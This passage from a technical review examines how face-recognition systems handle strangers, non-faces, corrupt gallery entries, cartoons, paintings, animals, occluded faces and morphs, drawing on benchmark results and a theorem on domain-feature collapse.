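| VGGFace2 network, IJB-C | 32.2% | 37.5% |
| ArcFace, IJB-C | 77.2% | 70.6% |

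The negatives probably explain why the adapter made ArcFace worse on IJB-C. The UCCS negatives came from the same campus cameras as the probes, but the IJB-C negatives came from LFW, whose photographs are much cleaner than many IJB-C probes. Vareto and colleagues suspect that the adapter became tuned to good photographs and rejected poor ones of enrolled people. When they took the negatives from IJB-C itself, adapters beat the original embeddings at low false-positive rates, but those negatives included the same people as the test's strangers, which an operator can rarely arrange.

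The UCCS probes included background patches that the face detector had mistaken for faces. The table doesn't separate these patches from strangers, but Vareto and colleagues plotted the patches' embedding lengths. With the original VGGFace2 network, these overlapped considerably with the lengths for enrolled people and strangers. This is some of the most direct evidence that a length threshold can miss real non-faces.

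They also trained an adapter with a loss that pushes the embeddings of negatives towards zero length. The embedding lengths of background patches then peaked near zero but still spread over the whole range. So training on strangers' faces helped with non-faces too, although many non-faces still had embeddings as long as an enrolled person's.

### The ranks of a person's other photographs

Galleries often hold several photographs of each person. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* uses these to check the top match. If the probe shows the matched person, that person's other photographs should also rank near the top. If the probe shows a stranger, the top match may result from a shared expression, beard or lighting, and the matched person's other photographs may rank much lower.

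The method needs four enrolled photographs per person and uses ranks rather than scores. It finds the photograph that best matches the probe, then passes the ranks of that person's other three photographs to a small neural network. Ranks of 2, 3 and 4 suggest an enrolled person, while ranks of 310, 1,254 and 2,890 suggest a stranger. To get training examples, the researchers searched the gallery twice for each probe, once with that person's photographs and once without.

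With good probes, accuracy ranged from 87.80% for one demographic group with FaceNet, an older network, to 98.58% for another with AdaFace. Guessing would score 50%. The researchers then shrank the probes from 224 × 224 pixels to 28 × 28. For the group with 87.80%, FaceNet's accuracy fell to exactly 50%. Newer networks held up much better, as a second dataset shows:

| Network | Women, good probes | Women, shrunken probes | Men, good probes | Men, shrunken probes |
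|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 96.3% | 50.0% | 93.8% | 50.0% |
| ArcFace | 93.4% | 70.1% | 95.7% | 71.9% |
| AdaFace | 95.1% | 93.9% | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| TransFace | 96.3% | 92.4% | 97.6% | 91.6% |

The comparison with an ordinary threshold is less convincing. On good probes of one group, the rank method scored 97.7% and the threshold 71.4%. But the researchers set the threshold to allow one false identification in 10,000 searches, which rejects many enrolled people, and then scored it on a test that counts both kinds of error equally. A looser threshold would probably have done better. They also trained a separate rank classifier for each demographic group and each kind of image damage, so an operator would have to know the kind of damage in advance.

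All the probes in the experiments were faces: original photographs, blurred or shrunken ones, faces seen through simulated air turbulence, and people in sunglasses. The method would probably reject a non-face image, such as wallpaper, that happened to resemble one photograph of a person, because that person's other photographs would rank low. It might do worse if all four of a person's enrolled photographs were blurred, because a blurred probe of a stranger could match all of them and look like a genuine match. The main experiments altered only the probes, so they didn't test this.

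### A search through two million faces

All these rules need a cutoff. A fixed cutoff such as 0.7 has an unknown error rate, because the highest of two million scores can be high by chance. *Contamination at the Operating Point* measured that probability directly to find test subjects who also appear in WebFace42M, but the procedure would work for any gallery.

The audit kept one reference embedding for each of the 2,059,907 identities in WebFace42M. It compared up to eight photographs of each IJB-C subject with every reference embedding and kept the highest score. To measure how high this score gets when a person is absent from the references, it compared each of 4,000 reference embeddings with all the others. The highest scores from these searches form a *null distribution*, with a median of 0.3959 and a maximum of 0.5403. The audit set its cutoff at the 99.9th percentile, 0.5208, so about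 one in 1,000 faces absent from the references should score above it.

These scores are far higher than random directions would produce. The best of two million random cosines in 512 dimensions would typically be about 0.22, and only one search in 1,000 would exceed 0.27. Most pairs of faces do look almost random, but the most similar pairs do not. The following table compares random directions with another network's scores for different people who were not in its training set:

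| Share of pairs above the score | Random directions | Real faces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.21 | 0.53 |

A threshold based on the average and standard deviation of the scores would therefore be much too low for a large gallery. (Some of the highest scores may come from one person under two names, since the audit removed such duplicates only above 0.70.)

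The cutoff of 0.5208 flagged 510 of 3,567 IJB-C subjects as present in WebFace42M. A person inspected 100 of the matches and could judge only 58, because the reference images for the rest had no usable face. After weighting by score, 69.2% of the judged matches showed the same person, with a 95% interval of 57% to 82%. If all the unjudgeable matches were wrong, the share would be 50.7%.

At an error rate of one in 1,000, we would expect about four false flags among 3,567 people, or at most 29 if each of a person's eight photographs has a separate chance of causing one. If the unjudgeable matches were wrong as often as the others, the inspection implies about 157 false flags, or about 93 at the top of that interval. The calibration seems to have worked much better on cleaner photographs. Three other datasets, whose creators photographed volunteers instead of collecting celebrity pictures from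 the web, had three flags among 1,522 people.

### Faceless references that match many people

Part of the problem came from the reference images. Of all the flags, 34.5% pointed to a reference with no discernible face, against a base rate of 3.3%. These references included blank crops, uniform fields of colour and severely blurred images. Just 30 references accounted for 184 of the flags. Such references are *hubs*, which are near neighbours of unusually many other embeddings.

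Of the 42 matches that the inspector couldn't judge, 37 had scores between 0.52 and 0.60. A higher cutoff would remove many of them, but also some real matches. Between 0.60 and 1.00, the share of judged matches that were correct stayed at roughly 70% to 78%, so a higher score was not much more trustworthy once a reference had a usable face.

The hubs are also relevant to whether blank images land near degraded faces. IJB-C includes many poor video frames, and the audit kept each subject's best score over up to eight images, so one bad frame was enough to match a faceless reference. This fits the unrecognizable-face cluster that Deng and colleagues found. But if 3.3% of all references were faceless, about 130 of the 4,000 in the null distribution should have been faceless too. Two all-black crops would have scored 1 with each other, yet no score in the null exceeded 0.5403. The base rate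 may describe a different set of images, or faceless references may match photographs of faces without closely resembling one another, but the reported figures aren't enough to tell.

### Real false detections in a watchlist search

The UCCS challenge is one of the few face-recognition tests that count non-faces as errors. *Unconstrained Face Detection and Open-Set Face Recognition Challenge* (2017), which describes the first edition, points out that the open-set test in IJB-A, an earlier benchmark, doesn't penalize a system for identifying a false detection as a person. For the third edition, described in *Watchlist Challenge* (2024), Kasım, Boult and colleagues enrolled 1,000 people with ten photographs each. The test set of 20,534 campus photographs contained about 31,500 faces of enrolled people and 25,900 of unknown people. Systems also had to reject any non-faces that their own detectors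 had marked as faces.

The table gives the share of enrolled faces that three of the systems identified correctly. The adapter was the one by Vareto and colleagues.

| False identifications allowed | AdaFace | AdaFace with adapter | MagFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 photographs | 11.1% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| 1 per 100 photographs | 31.6% | 32.6% | 31.4% |
| 1 per 10 photographs | 74.3% | 74.6% | 62.3% |
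| 1 per photograph | 92.1% | 88.6% | 70.9% |

MagFace had a handicap. The organizers paired it with an older face detector and lowered the detector's thresholds to catch blurred and turned faces, which also produced a flood of false detections. With no match threshold at all, the system made 25.6 false identifications per photograph. The test has only about 1.3 unknown faces per photograph, so roughly 24 of these must have come from false detections. (A few may contain part of a face, because a detection counted as false if it overlapped too little with the labelled box.)

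A loose match threshold cut false identifications from 25.6 to 1 per photograph, while the share of correctly identified faces fell only from 73.6% to 70.9%. Most false detections must therefore have scored lower than most enrolled people. The strict settings lost far more correct identifications, but those results combine strangers with false detections, so they don't show how many non-faces had high scores.

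Kasım and colleagues also separately measured how often systems rejected false detections (non-faces) and strangers, at thresholds low enough to keep every correct identification. DaliFace, a system trained on artificially distorted faces, rejected 36% of non-faces, while the best systems rejected only about 2% of strangers. With DaliFace, non-faces thus tended to score lower than strangers, but 64% of them still scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring correctly identified face.

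An operator also has to choose the threshold before seeing the probes. When Kasım and colleagues chose thresholds on a separate validation set, some systems made about as many false identifications on the test photographs as planned, but others missed the target by a wide margin.

### Strangers, non-faces and corrupt enrolments

The system returns "no match" when a probe fails the match threshold, meaning it doesn't resemble any enrolled person closely enough. The probe could be a clear photograph of a stranger or a crop of wallpaper. This result is enough for a door lock, but if an operator used it to enrol new visitors automatically, the system would also enrol images that aren't faces.

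A second, lower threshold could separate strangers from non-faces only if strangers scored higher. In a gallery of 1,000, a stranger's best score would be about 0.15 with the network in the table of face pairs, and a random direction's would be about 0.14, a difference too small to be useful. The difference looks much more promising with two million references, where the typical best score was 0.40 for real faces in the audit and would be about 0.22 for random directions. But this amounts to a nearest-neighbour detector with a very large reference collection, and it fails for non-faces whose embeddings are near a hub.

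A corrupt gallery image causes the opposite error. If an all-black crop gets into the gallery under Ann's name, no match threshold will reject later black crops, because they match the enrolled crop perfectly. The gap between Ann's match score and the second-best person's is probably also large. Extreme-value calibration gives a black probe a score of exactly 1, because its distance to the enrolled crop is zero.

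Enrolling several photographs per person helps. If Ann has three good photographs besides the black crop, with cosines of 0.7 to one another and 0 to the black crop, the average of all four embeddings has a cosine of about 0.35 with a black probe. That passes a threshold of 0.3 but fails one of 0.5. The rank method would probably reject the probe at any threshold, because Ann's good photographs would rank far below the black one, but this method can't help if all her photographs are black.

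An operator can check a gallery for hubs, enrolled entries that are the top match for unusually many inputs, before any probe arrives. If 10,000 photographs of strangers are compared with a gallery of 1,000 people, each enrolled person will be the top match ten times on average, so one who is the top match 500 times is probably a hub. The test set should also include blurred and blank images, because the embeddings of clear portraits may never be close to that of an enrolled black square.

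## Does training on faces alone erase the signs that an input is not a face?

Every detector described so far relies on non-faces having embeddings that differ from those of ordinary faces. If training removed that difference, no score computed from the embedding could restore it. *Domain Feature Collapse*, a paper about image classifiers in general, argues that training on a single kind of image removes such differences. If a network is trained only on X-rays, for example, the fact that a picture is an X-ray doesn't help distinguish one disease from another, so nothing in training leads the network to record it.

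### The theorem

The argument uses *mutual information*, written $I(a;b)$, which measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If half of all inputs are faces, the mutual information between the embedding and "face or not" is 1 bit when faces can always be identified from the embedding, and zero when the embedding doesn't help at all.

The theorem splits an image $x$ into class features $x_y$, which determine its class $y$, and domain features $x_d$, which show what kind of picture it is. It assumes that:

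- the domain features are independent of the class features;
- every training image comes from the same domain;
- the representation $z$ is a function of the image and is *sufficient*, meaning that it keeps everything in the image that helps to predict the class;
- training finds the sufficient representation with the lowest value of

$$\mathcal{L}=I(x;z)-\beta\,I(z;y).$$

The first term penalizes information that $z$ keeps about the image, the second rewards information about the class, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. Under these assumptions, $I(x_d;z)=0$, so $z$ contains no information about $x_d$.

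The proof compares representations by size. Because $z$ is a function of $x$, the first term equals the entropy $H(z)$, roughly the average number of bits needed to write $z$ down. All sufficient representations have the same $I(z;y)$, so the best one has the smallest $H(z)$, with just enough bits to record the class. A representation that also recorded the domain features would need extra bits, and one that recorded only the domain features would contain no information about the class.

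Suppose four people appear equally often in the training set, and a domain feature takes two values equally often. A representation that records only the person takes 2 bits, and one that also records the domain feature takes 3. With $\beta=5$, the loss is $2-10=-8$ for the first representation and $3-10=-7$ for the second, so training drops the domain feature.

Mutual information depends on which images we count. This theorem applies only to training images, but an operator wants to know about inputs unlike them. Suppose $x_d$ always lies between 0 and 1 in training, and the network computes $z=x_y+\max(0,\,x_d-1)$. On the training images $z$ equals $x_y$, so it has no information about $x_d$. But an input with $x_d=5$ shifts $z$ by 4, which a detector might well pick up.

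*Beyond the Class Subspace*, a follow-up by the same group, closes this gap for linear models. Training usually penalizes large weights, so a linear model gives zero weight to any direction that doesn't help predict the class. A shift in that direction has no effect on $z$. Deep networks are not linear, so they only tend to behave this way.

### Partial collapse

*Domain Feature Collapse* accepts that real networks may not compress fully, and uses Fano's inequality to cover the cases in between. If faces and non-faces are equally common, $d$ records which one an input is, and a detector has error rate $e$, then

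$$-e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e)\;\ge\;1-I(d;z).$$

If the embedding contains only half a bit of information about $d$, every possible detector has an error rate of at least 11%. Conversely, if a detector has an error rate of 1%, the embedding must contain at least 0.92 bits of information about $d$.

A bad detector proves much less than a good one, because it may fail to use information that the embedding contains. The paper acknowledges this and says that its experiments don't measure the mutual information or show that it is zero.

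### Experiments on eleven kinds of picture

The benchmark has 11 datasets, each with one kind of picture: butterflies, playing cards, colon tissue, kidney tissue, satellite images, clothes, food, rubbish, plant leaves, rocks and yoga poses. For each dataset, the researchers withheld a random third of the classes, trained on the rest, and repeated this five times. They tested detectors on the withheld classes, which are in-domain novelties, and on out-of-domain pictures such as handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, places and chest X-rays.

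They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on each dataset. They also tested DINOv2, a general-purpose network trained on varied images without labels, both fine-tuned and *frozen*, with its original weights. The table gives the average FPR95 over ten datasets, leaving out rocks.

| Network and detector | Withheld classes | Out-of-domain pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned ResNet, highest class probability | 61.8% | 38.9% |
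| Fine-tuned ResNet, nearest neighbours | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Fine-tuned ResNet, Mahalanobis distance | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| Fine-tuned DINOv2, nearest neighbours | 61.9% | 25.4% |
| Frozen DINOv2, nearest neighbours | 79.7% | 0.9% |

(*Beyond the Class Subspace* defines FPR95 the other way round from earlier sections, as the share of ordinary images rejected when the detector catches 95% of the novel ones. The earlier paper seems to do the same.)

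The 38.9% seems very high for a task as easy as telling a satellite image from a handwritten digit. Mahalanobis distance lowers it to 16.2% with the same network, so more than half of the failure came from the detector and not from missing information. The difference is even larger for textures, the category closest to wallpaper. With the colon-tissue network, their FPR95 was 96.1% using the highest class probability and 13.2% using Mahalanobis distance.

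The two DINOv2 rows are better evidence for collapse because they share an architecture and a type of detector. Fine-tuning on one kind of picture raised the out-of-domain FPR95 from 0.9% to 25.4%, which is a large but far from complete loss of detection ability.

A third training method, *supervised contrastive learning*, may be closer to face recognition because it pulls embeddings of the same class together and pushes other classes away, much as face-recognition losses do. A ResNet trained this way had an out-of-domain FPR95 of 32.9% with nearest neighbours and 34.7% with Mahalanobis distance, worse than the fine-tuned ResNet on both. However, the contrastive ResNet started from random weights, so the lack of pretraining may explain some of the difference.

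*Beyond the Class Subspace* measured the *effective rank* of embeddings, which is roughly the number of directions in which they vary appreciably. On six of eight datasets, the fine-tuned ResNet's embeddings had an effective rank close to the number of training classes. For colon tissue it was 5.2, with six classes and 2,048 available dimensions. Training evidently shrank the signs that an image is novel but did not remove them, since novel images still had larger components outside the main directions than ordinary images did in 38 of 40 training runs.

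### A filter that uses both kinds of features

The frozen and fine-tuned networks fail in opposite ways, so *Domain Feature Collapse* combines them in two stages. The first stage measures the distance from an image's frozen DINOv2 features to those of the 50th nearest training image, and rejects the image if the distance exceeds a threshold that 99% of training images fall within. The second stage applies an ordinary detector to the fine-tuned network's features. When the second stage used a nearest-neighbour detector, the ResNet's out-of-domain FPR95 fell from 25.8% to 2.5%, while its FPR95 for withheld classes stayed at about 64%.

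For faces, the first stage alone is probably the better design. A withheld class corresponds to a person who was not in the training set, but that person's face is still in-domain, so the frozen network's poor score on withheld classes is more of an advantage than a flaw.

Setting the threshold also requires clean reference images. The rock dataset includes outliers such as a kitchen with a marble countertop, which raised the threshold so much that the filtered nearest-neighbour detector still had an out-of-domain FPR95 of 52.5%. Setting the threshold at the 98th percentile instead of the 99th cut this to 27.9%. MS1MV3 could have the same problem. If its probable non-photographs and its defective crops don't overlap, they make up about 1.5% of the set, so a threshold that rejects only 1% of training images would accept at least a third of them.

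The larger obstacle is that the first stage needs the image. An operator with only stored face embeddings can't compute DINOv2 features from them.

A vendor could instead change the training. *Beyond the Class Subspace* adds a second task, in which the network predicts the part of DINOv2's features that doesn't depend on the class. This cut the ResNet's average out-of-domain FPR95 with Mahalanobis distance from 25.6% to 13.9%, and the trained network doesn't need DINOv2 to run.

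### Does the argument apply to faces?

Neither benchmark includes a face dataset. The yoga pictures show people but are labeled by pose rather than identity. Applying the result to face recognition is therefore an inference, and its strength depends on how well the theorem's assumptions fit that task.

The assumption that a feature is independent of the class fits the signs of a face poorly. Some signs, such as a nose near the middle, hardly vary in an aligned training set. A constant feature has zero mutual information with any representation, however the network learned it, so the theorem is trivial for such signs, and its proof excludes constant features. Other signs, such as eye shape or skin tone, do vary, but they help to identify the person. They are therefore not independent of the class, and a good face network should keep them.

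But a network can keep a measurement without checking what it is measuring. Alignment always puts the eyes in the same place, so a network could learn to measure the width of the dark patch there without testing whether the patch is an eye. It would then also give a width for a shirt button in that place.

ArcFace embeddings of the same person still differ after training, so the network clearly does not compress images fully. A fully compressed network would record only which training person an image shows, which takes at most 16.5 bits for a training set the size of MS1MV3, and would give all photographs of one person the same embedding.

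The geometry also differs. The networks in the *Beyond the Class Subspace* benchmark had at most 67 training classes and hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which leaves many directions where an odd image can stand out. A face network has 512 dimensions and is trained on far more people than that, so identity may use every dimension. That would rule out a collapse to a few directions, but it could also leave no spare direction where a non-face would look unusual.

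Face training sets contain some out-of-domain images, but these may make out-of-domain inputs harder to detect. When a painting is labelled with its sitter's name, ArcFace's loss pulls it towards the same centre as the sitter's photographs, which teaches the network to ignore the difference between paint and skin. An all-black crop labelled with someone's name has a similar effect.

### What face embeddings keep besides identity

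Face embeddings keep many details that a system doesn't need for matching. Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Identity*, trained a small network to predict 113 attributes from FaceNet and ArcFace embeddings. They called 39 attributes easily predictable because the network's balanced accuracy, which gives both answers equal weight, was above 90% on all test images. Another 35, which they called predictable, passed 90% only on the half of the predictions in which the network was most confident.

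Hairstyles, beards, make-up and glasses were among the easiest. Some of these are really clues to identity, because many people keep the same beard for years, and lipstick partly follows from gender. Glasses are better evidence that training leaves irrelevant details in place, since the same person may wear them in one photograph and not in the next. Terhörst and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that embeddings reveal whether an image came from a still photograph or a video. (The accuracies on one of their two datasets may be flattering, because they removed about half of its labels to keep only clear cases.)

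More recent evidence comes from Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Unmasking Face Embeddings*. They fitted a linear map from face embeddings $a$ to the embeddings of CLIP, a general-purpose network trained on images and text:

$$\tilde c=(a-\mu_a)W+\mu_c,$$

where $\mu_a$ and $\mu_c$ are the average embeddings of the training faces in the two networks. They chose the matrix $W$ by least squares on 3,500 faces, then gave the mapped embeddings of 1,500 faces of other people to an image generator that accepts CLIP embeddings. CLIP judged seven attributes in each generated picture and in the original: gender, age band, glasses, beard, expression, hair shade and baldness.

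With the mapped embeddings, the two judgements agreed 76–83% of the time. They agreed 58–63% of the time for the controls without a learned map, about what two unrelated faces would give, and 83–87% of the time when the generator received the original image's true CLIP embedding. With one of the two generators, the mapped embeddings closed 70–81% of the gap in agreement between the random control and the true CLIP embedding, depending on the face network. A linear map can't add information about the person, so the face embeddings must have contained these attributes.

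### Why attributes don't answer the question

These results show that face networks don't compress fully, so the theorem doesn't imply that they lose all information about the domain. But the results don't establish that this information remains, because all the test images were faces. Attributes such as beards also vary among the training images, whereas whether an image shows a face hardly does.

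Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, one for beards and one for glasses, and faces fill the whole square from 0 to 1. Both attributes can be read perfectly from the embedding. If a wallpaper crop lands at (0.9, 0.1), it can't be distinguished from a bearded person without glasses using those two numbers. A detector could identify the crop only if it landed outside the square or if the embedding had a third coordinate that differed between faces and wallpaper.

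The generated pictures don't help either. The map adds the average CLIP embedding of a face to everything it maps, so even an embedding with no useful content should produce something face-like. When Rubab and colleagues replaced $W$ with a random matrix, the generator drew nearly the same generic face each time. It might also draw a generic face when the input is a picture of something else, such as wallpaper.

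Comparing networks has a similar limit. In *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Rubab, Tong and Ross rotated ArcFace embeddings to align them with AdaFace embeddings. On one dataset, this raised the share of ArcFace queries whose best AdaFace match was the right person from 0.6% to 98.5%. The two networks evidently arrange faces in nearly the same way. But the researchers fitted and tested the rotation on faces, so the networks could still map wallpaper to quite different places.

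The lower match scores of false detections in the campus watchlist test are more relevant evidence against collapse than the unrecognizable-face cluster, although those scores overlapped heavily with the scores of real faces. The cluster shows that embeddings can separate badly degraded images from clear ones, but degraded faces are still faces, and large training sets contain some of them.

One could test this directly by training a small classifier on the frozen embeddings of faces and several kinds of non-face, then testing it on faces and a kind of non-face it has not seen. If its error rate were only 1% on an equal mix of the two, Fano's inequality would rule out a collapse for that kind of input. Failure would be harder to interpret because, as Terhörst and colleagues warn about attributes, a classifier may miss a pattern that is present if the pattern is too complex or the training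 examples are too few.

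## Which out-of-domain inputs produce normal-looking embeddings?

Cartoons, statues, dogs and printed photographs seem the most likely to produce normal-looking embeddings. They all have eyes, a nose and a mouth in roughly the arrangement that face alignment is designed for, so a face-recognition network can measure these features much as it measures a living person's. Wallpaper has no eyes, which might leave some trace in its embedding.

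### Cartoons

In *Minimizing Embedding Distortion for Robust Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Shaked, Goldman and Shayer (2024) tested an ArcFace network on 20,000 pictures of 2,000 cartoon characters. At a threshold that accepted 1% of different-character pairs, the network accepted only 4.85% of same-character pairs. A network that couldn't tell the characters apart at all would have accepted 1%. On the photographs in IJB-C, ArcFace accepted 96.18% of same-person pairs at a threshold that accepted one in 10,000 different-person pairs.

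The share of accepted pairs doesn't tell an operator where cartoon embeddings lie, because the threshold came from the cartoons' own scores. Suppose pictures of different characters have an average cosine of 0.60 and pictures of the same character average 0.62. If every score were 0.60 lower, the threshold would fall by the same amount and the share of accepted pairs wouldn't change. But with an average of 0.60 between different characters, cartoons form a cluster, and an operator could compute its centre and check whether new inputs fall near it. With an average of zero, they are scattered, and a detector that looks for one cluster would miss them.

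Shaked and colleagues also started from CLIP, the general-purpose image and text network, and trained it on 5.8 million photographs of faces. The table shows the share of same-character or same-person pairs that each version accepted.

| Network | Cartoons, FMR of 1 in 100 | IJB-C, FMR of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 33.0% | 27.4% |
| Trained on faces, contrastive loss | 20.1% | 55.2% |
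| Trained on faces, ArcFace loss | 10.1% | 60.1% |
| Contrastive loss, with a penalty for changing embeddings | 39.7% | 41.0% |

Training CLIP on photographs of faces made it better at recognizing faces and worse at telling cartoon characters apart, which fits the argument that a network drops what its training task doesn't need. But it may still place all cartoons in an unusual region of the embedding space.

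### Paintings and statues

Painted portraits keep much more of a person's identity. *ArtFace* (Poh, George and Marcel, 2025) used 766 historical paintings of 210 sitters and kept a fifth of the sitters for testing. An unmodified 100-layer face-recognition network accepted 55.1% of same-sitter pairs at an FMR of 1%, and 29.9% at 0.1%. A commercial system did slightly better, at 58.1% and 34.3%.

These rates are far too low for a border gate, but they show that a painting's embedding is often close to those of other paintings of the same person. The embedding also seems to encode some of the style. Poh and colleagues found surprisingly high scores for some pairs of different sitters, typically when one artist had copied an earlier portrait, or when the sitters looked alike and were portrayed in a similar style or by the same artist. If a gallery included one such portrait, others could falsely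 match it.

The study compared paintings only with other paintings, so it doesn't show how close their embeddings are to those of photographs. A density detector would catch paintings only if brushwork and flat colour move their embeddings away from those of all photographs. There may be some such shift, since Sokolova and colleagues' classifier learned to detect a painting effect among other alterations, but their accuracy figures cover all the alterations together.

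I know of no comparable measurement for statues on a face-recognition network. Kargın's bronze dwarfs went through general-purpose networks instead.

### Drawings and paintings in the training data

The October 2026 audit by Dias and colleagues found about 51,000 probable cartoons, drawings, paintings and statues in MS1MV3, although researchers would usually call a cartoon or a painting out-of-distribution. Most people with any such pictures have only one, and the median share among these people is 2.8% of their images.

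Removing the flagged images cut the number of identities from 93,431 to 93,153, so every image of 278 identities had been flagged. Some of these may be mistakes by BLIP, the model that flagged the images. The rest are presumably invented characters or people known only from portraits, and the network learned a class centre for each of them, as it did for photographed celebrities.

This makes training images a poor reference set for a density detector. A new drawing of one of those 278 characters may have an embedding close to that character's class centre and so look normal. Requiring 50 near neighbours would help if the flagged images are scattered among the photographs, but not if thousands of them cluster by style.

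Removing the flagged images from the training set barely changed recognition of photographs, but the audit didn't compare the two networks' embeddings of new paintings. Dias and colleagues plan to release their training lists, so someone could train a network with the flagged images and one without them to make that comparison.

### Animal faces

In *Beyond Humans*, De Marsico, Jain and Miglino (2026) adapted FaceNet, a network trained on human faces, to recognize individual dogs, primates and cattle. They reasoned that many species share the triangle of eyes, nose and mouth, so features learned from people should still be useful. They compared the adapted FaceNet with a network trained on everyday objects and adapted in the same way.

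The object network did best on dogs, with 96.85% verification accuracy and the right dog as the top match 84.34% of the time. It also beat earlier specialized systems on cattle, while FaceNet was only competitive with them. Human-face features therefore seem usable for animals after retraining, but have no obvious advantage over general ones.

Retraining moves the embeddings, so these results don't show where an ordinary face-recognition network places a dog. If dog embeddings cluster separately from human ones, a density detector should find them easily. If the network encodes the distance between a dog's eyes as it would a person's, dog embeddings could fall among human ones, and only the match threshold would prevent a false match.

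The training data don't settle this either, because the MS1MV3 audit didn't cover animals and probably wouldn't have flagged an ordinary photograph of a dog. De Marsico and colleagues mention a dataset, PetFace, with 257,484 individual animals from 13 families, so a direct test looks easy. Its pictures are fairly well controlled, which would help separate the effect of being an animal from the effect of blur.

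### Masks, sunglasses and other occlusion

A partly covered face usually stays in domain, at least for a good network. In *OODFace*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2024) altered the photographs in LFW and measured how often networks correctly judged whether two pictures showed the same person. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Each figure for altered photographs is an average over five levels of severity.

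| Network | Original photographs | Random blocks over the face | Fringe and glasses | Make-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SphereFace | 98.2% | 86.1% | 93.2% | 96.6% |
| ArcFace | 99.5% | 94.6% | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| AdaFace | 99.8% | 98.4% | 99.3% | 99.7% |

A detector that rejected all these faces would throw away mostly good comparisons, especially with AdaFace.

Searching a large gallery is harder. *DeepFace-EMD* altered photographs by cropping them or drawing on masks and sunglasses, then searched a gallery of the unaltered originals. The next table gives the share of searches on the CALFW dataset in which the top match was the right person.

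| Network | Mask | Sunglasses | Random crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 96.8% | 51.1% | 79.1% |
| CosFace | 98.5% | 45.2% | 11.0% |
| FaceNet | 77.6% | 21.7% | 79.5% |

The figures for masks overstate performance because the gallery included the same photographs without the masks. On a separate set of masked faces, *DeepFace-EMD* found the right person only 39.8% of the time with ArcFace. Retraining on about 415,000 masked images raised this to just 41.6%. With sunglasses, ArcFace missed the right person in almost half the searches, even though the gallery included the same photographs without the sunglasses.

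A detector's usefulness here depends on where the embeddings from the failed searches end up. If sunglasses make Ann look like a new person, her embedding is far from everyone's and the system returns "no match". If they make her unrecognizable, her embedding moves towards the unrecognizable-face cluster, where it may match other people in sunglasses. Deng and colleagues included occlusion among their corruptions and found covered faces in that cluster, so severe occlusion seems to have the second effect. For ordinary sunglasses, the top match alone can't show which effect occurred.

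A partly covered face can also be both recognizable and close to the cluster. Suppose Ann's direction and the cluster centre are perpendicular, and the face's embedding lies exactly halfway between them. Its cosine with each is 0.71. That is easily high enough to match Ann, but the recognizability score is 0.29, well below Deng and colleagues' threshold of 0.60, so the system would answer "unsure" about a correct match.

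Many covered faces never get an embedding. The three commercial services that Kang, Chen and colleagues tested rejected 30% to 40% of the images with random blocks, often reporting that they had found no face. The most accurate service still scored 98.8% on the images it accepted.

### Printed photographs and synthetic faces

A good print of Ann's photograph should have Ann's embedding. Training teaches the network to ignore differences in camera, lighting and background, and probably also the difference between skin and glossy paper. The print's norm, distance from the cluster and density should look normal, and its match score should be high. A blurred print may have a shorter embedding, but a blurred photograph of Ann herself may have one too.

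Ibsen, Gonzalez-Soler and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Anomaly Detection for Facial Images*, expect their embedding-based detector to miss prints and video replays for this reason, though they didn't test it on either. Results from Kang, Chen and colleagues suggest a slim chance of detecting physical disguises. They made five masks from different materials and found that corrupting the images affected recognition of the masks differently from recognition of real faces. But using this difference as a check requires corrupting the image and embedding it again, so stored vectors aren't enough.

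A realistic synthetic face is out of domain by the definition used here because it doesn't show a real person, but its embedding should look like a stranger's. Researchers train face-recognition networks on artificial faces, which suggests that these faces have features in common with real ones. An image generator may leave traces in the pixels, but training a network to recognize identities doesn't reward it for preserving them. The match threshold would usually return "no match", which is correct in a search but doesn't stop someone from enrolling an invented person.

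### Morphed faces

A *morph* blends photographs of two people into one face. In the usual scenario, an accomplice with a clean record uses the morph to apply for a passport, and a criminal then travels on that passport. The fraud works if the photograph matches both people.

Embeddings explain why it can. Suppose the two people's embeddings are perpendicular, have length one and mix in the same proportions as the photographs (real networks won't do this exactly). An equal blend has a cosine of 0.71 with each person. If the criminal contributes only 30%, the cosines are

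$$\frac{0.7}{\sqrt{0.7^2+0.3^2}}\approx0.92\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{0.7^2+0.3^2}}\approx0.39,$$

for the accomplice and the criminal respectively. With a threshold of 0.3, both people pass.

The passport photograph alone gives an embedding-only detector little evidence. Embeddings of new people often lie between those of people the network already knows, so a density detector won't flag a point just because it lies between two faces. The embedding's norm might help, because the equal blend in this example has a length of only 0.71 before rescaling, but a real network may not show this effect.

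An operator with a trusted live photograph can detect morphs better by comparing it with the passport photograph. A genuine passport photograph should match its owner very well, while a morph should match only moderately well, so a detector can flag pairs whose cosine similarity is unusually low for the same person. *Face Re-morphing* (Jin, Nishigaki and Ohki, 2026) measured the *equal error rate*, averaged over four networks. This is the error rate at the threshold where the share of attacks missed equals the share of genuine pairs wrongly flagged.

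Plain cosine similarity had an equal error rate of 0.43% on FRLL-Morphs, but 11% on the harder FEI Morph Version 2. The FRLL figure comes from only 102 genuine pairs, so a single mistake is about 1% of them. On FEI, the rate was 1.7% when the criminal stood in front of the camera and 15% when the accomplice did. Some FEI morphs contain only 30% of the criminal, which would put them very close to the accomplice, as in the example.

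Jin and colleagues then added a step in which they blend the passport photograph with the live one and measure how much closer the blend is to the live photograph than the original passport photograph was. The similarity hardly changes if the passport photograph is genuine, because both pictures already show the same person, but it rises if the passport photograph is a morph, because the blend contains more of the live person.

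| Detection score | FRLL-Morphs | FEI Morph Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cosine | 0.43% | 11% |
| Change after blending by facial landmarks | 0.10% | 8.6% |
| Change after blending with a diffusion model | 0.70% | 7.2% |
| Change after blending with StyleGAN2-ADA | 6.8% | 17% |

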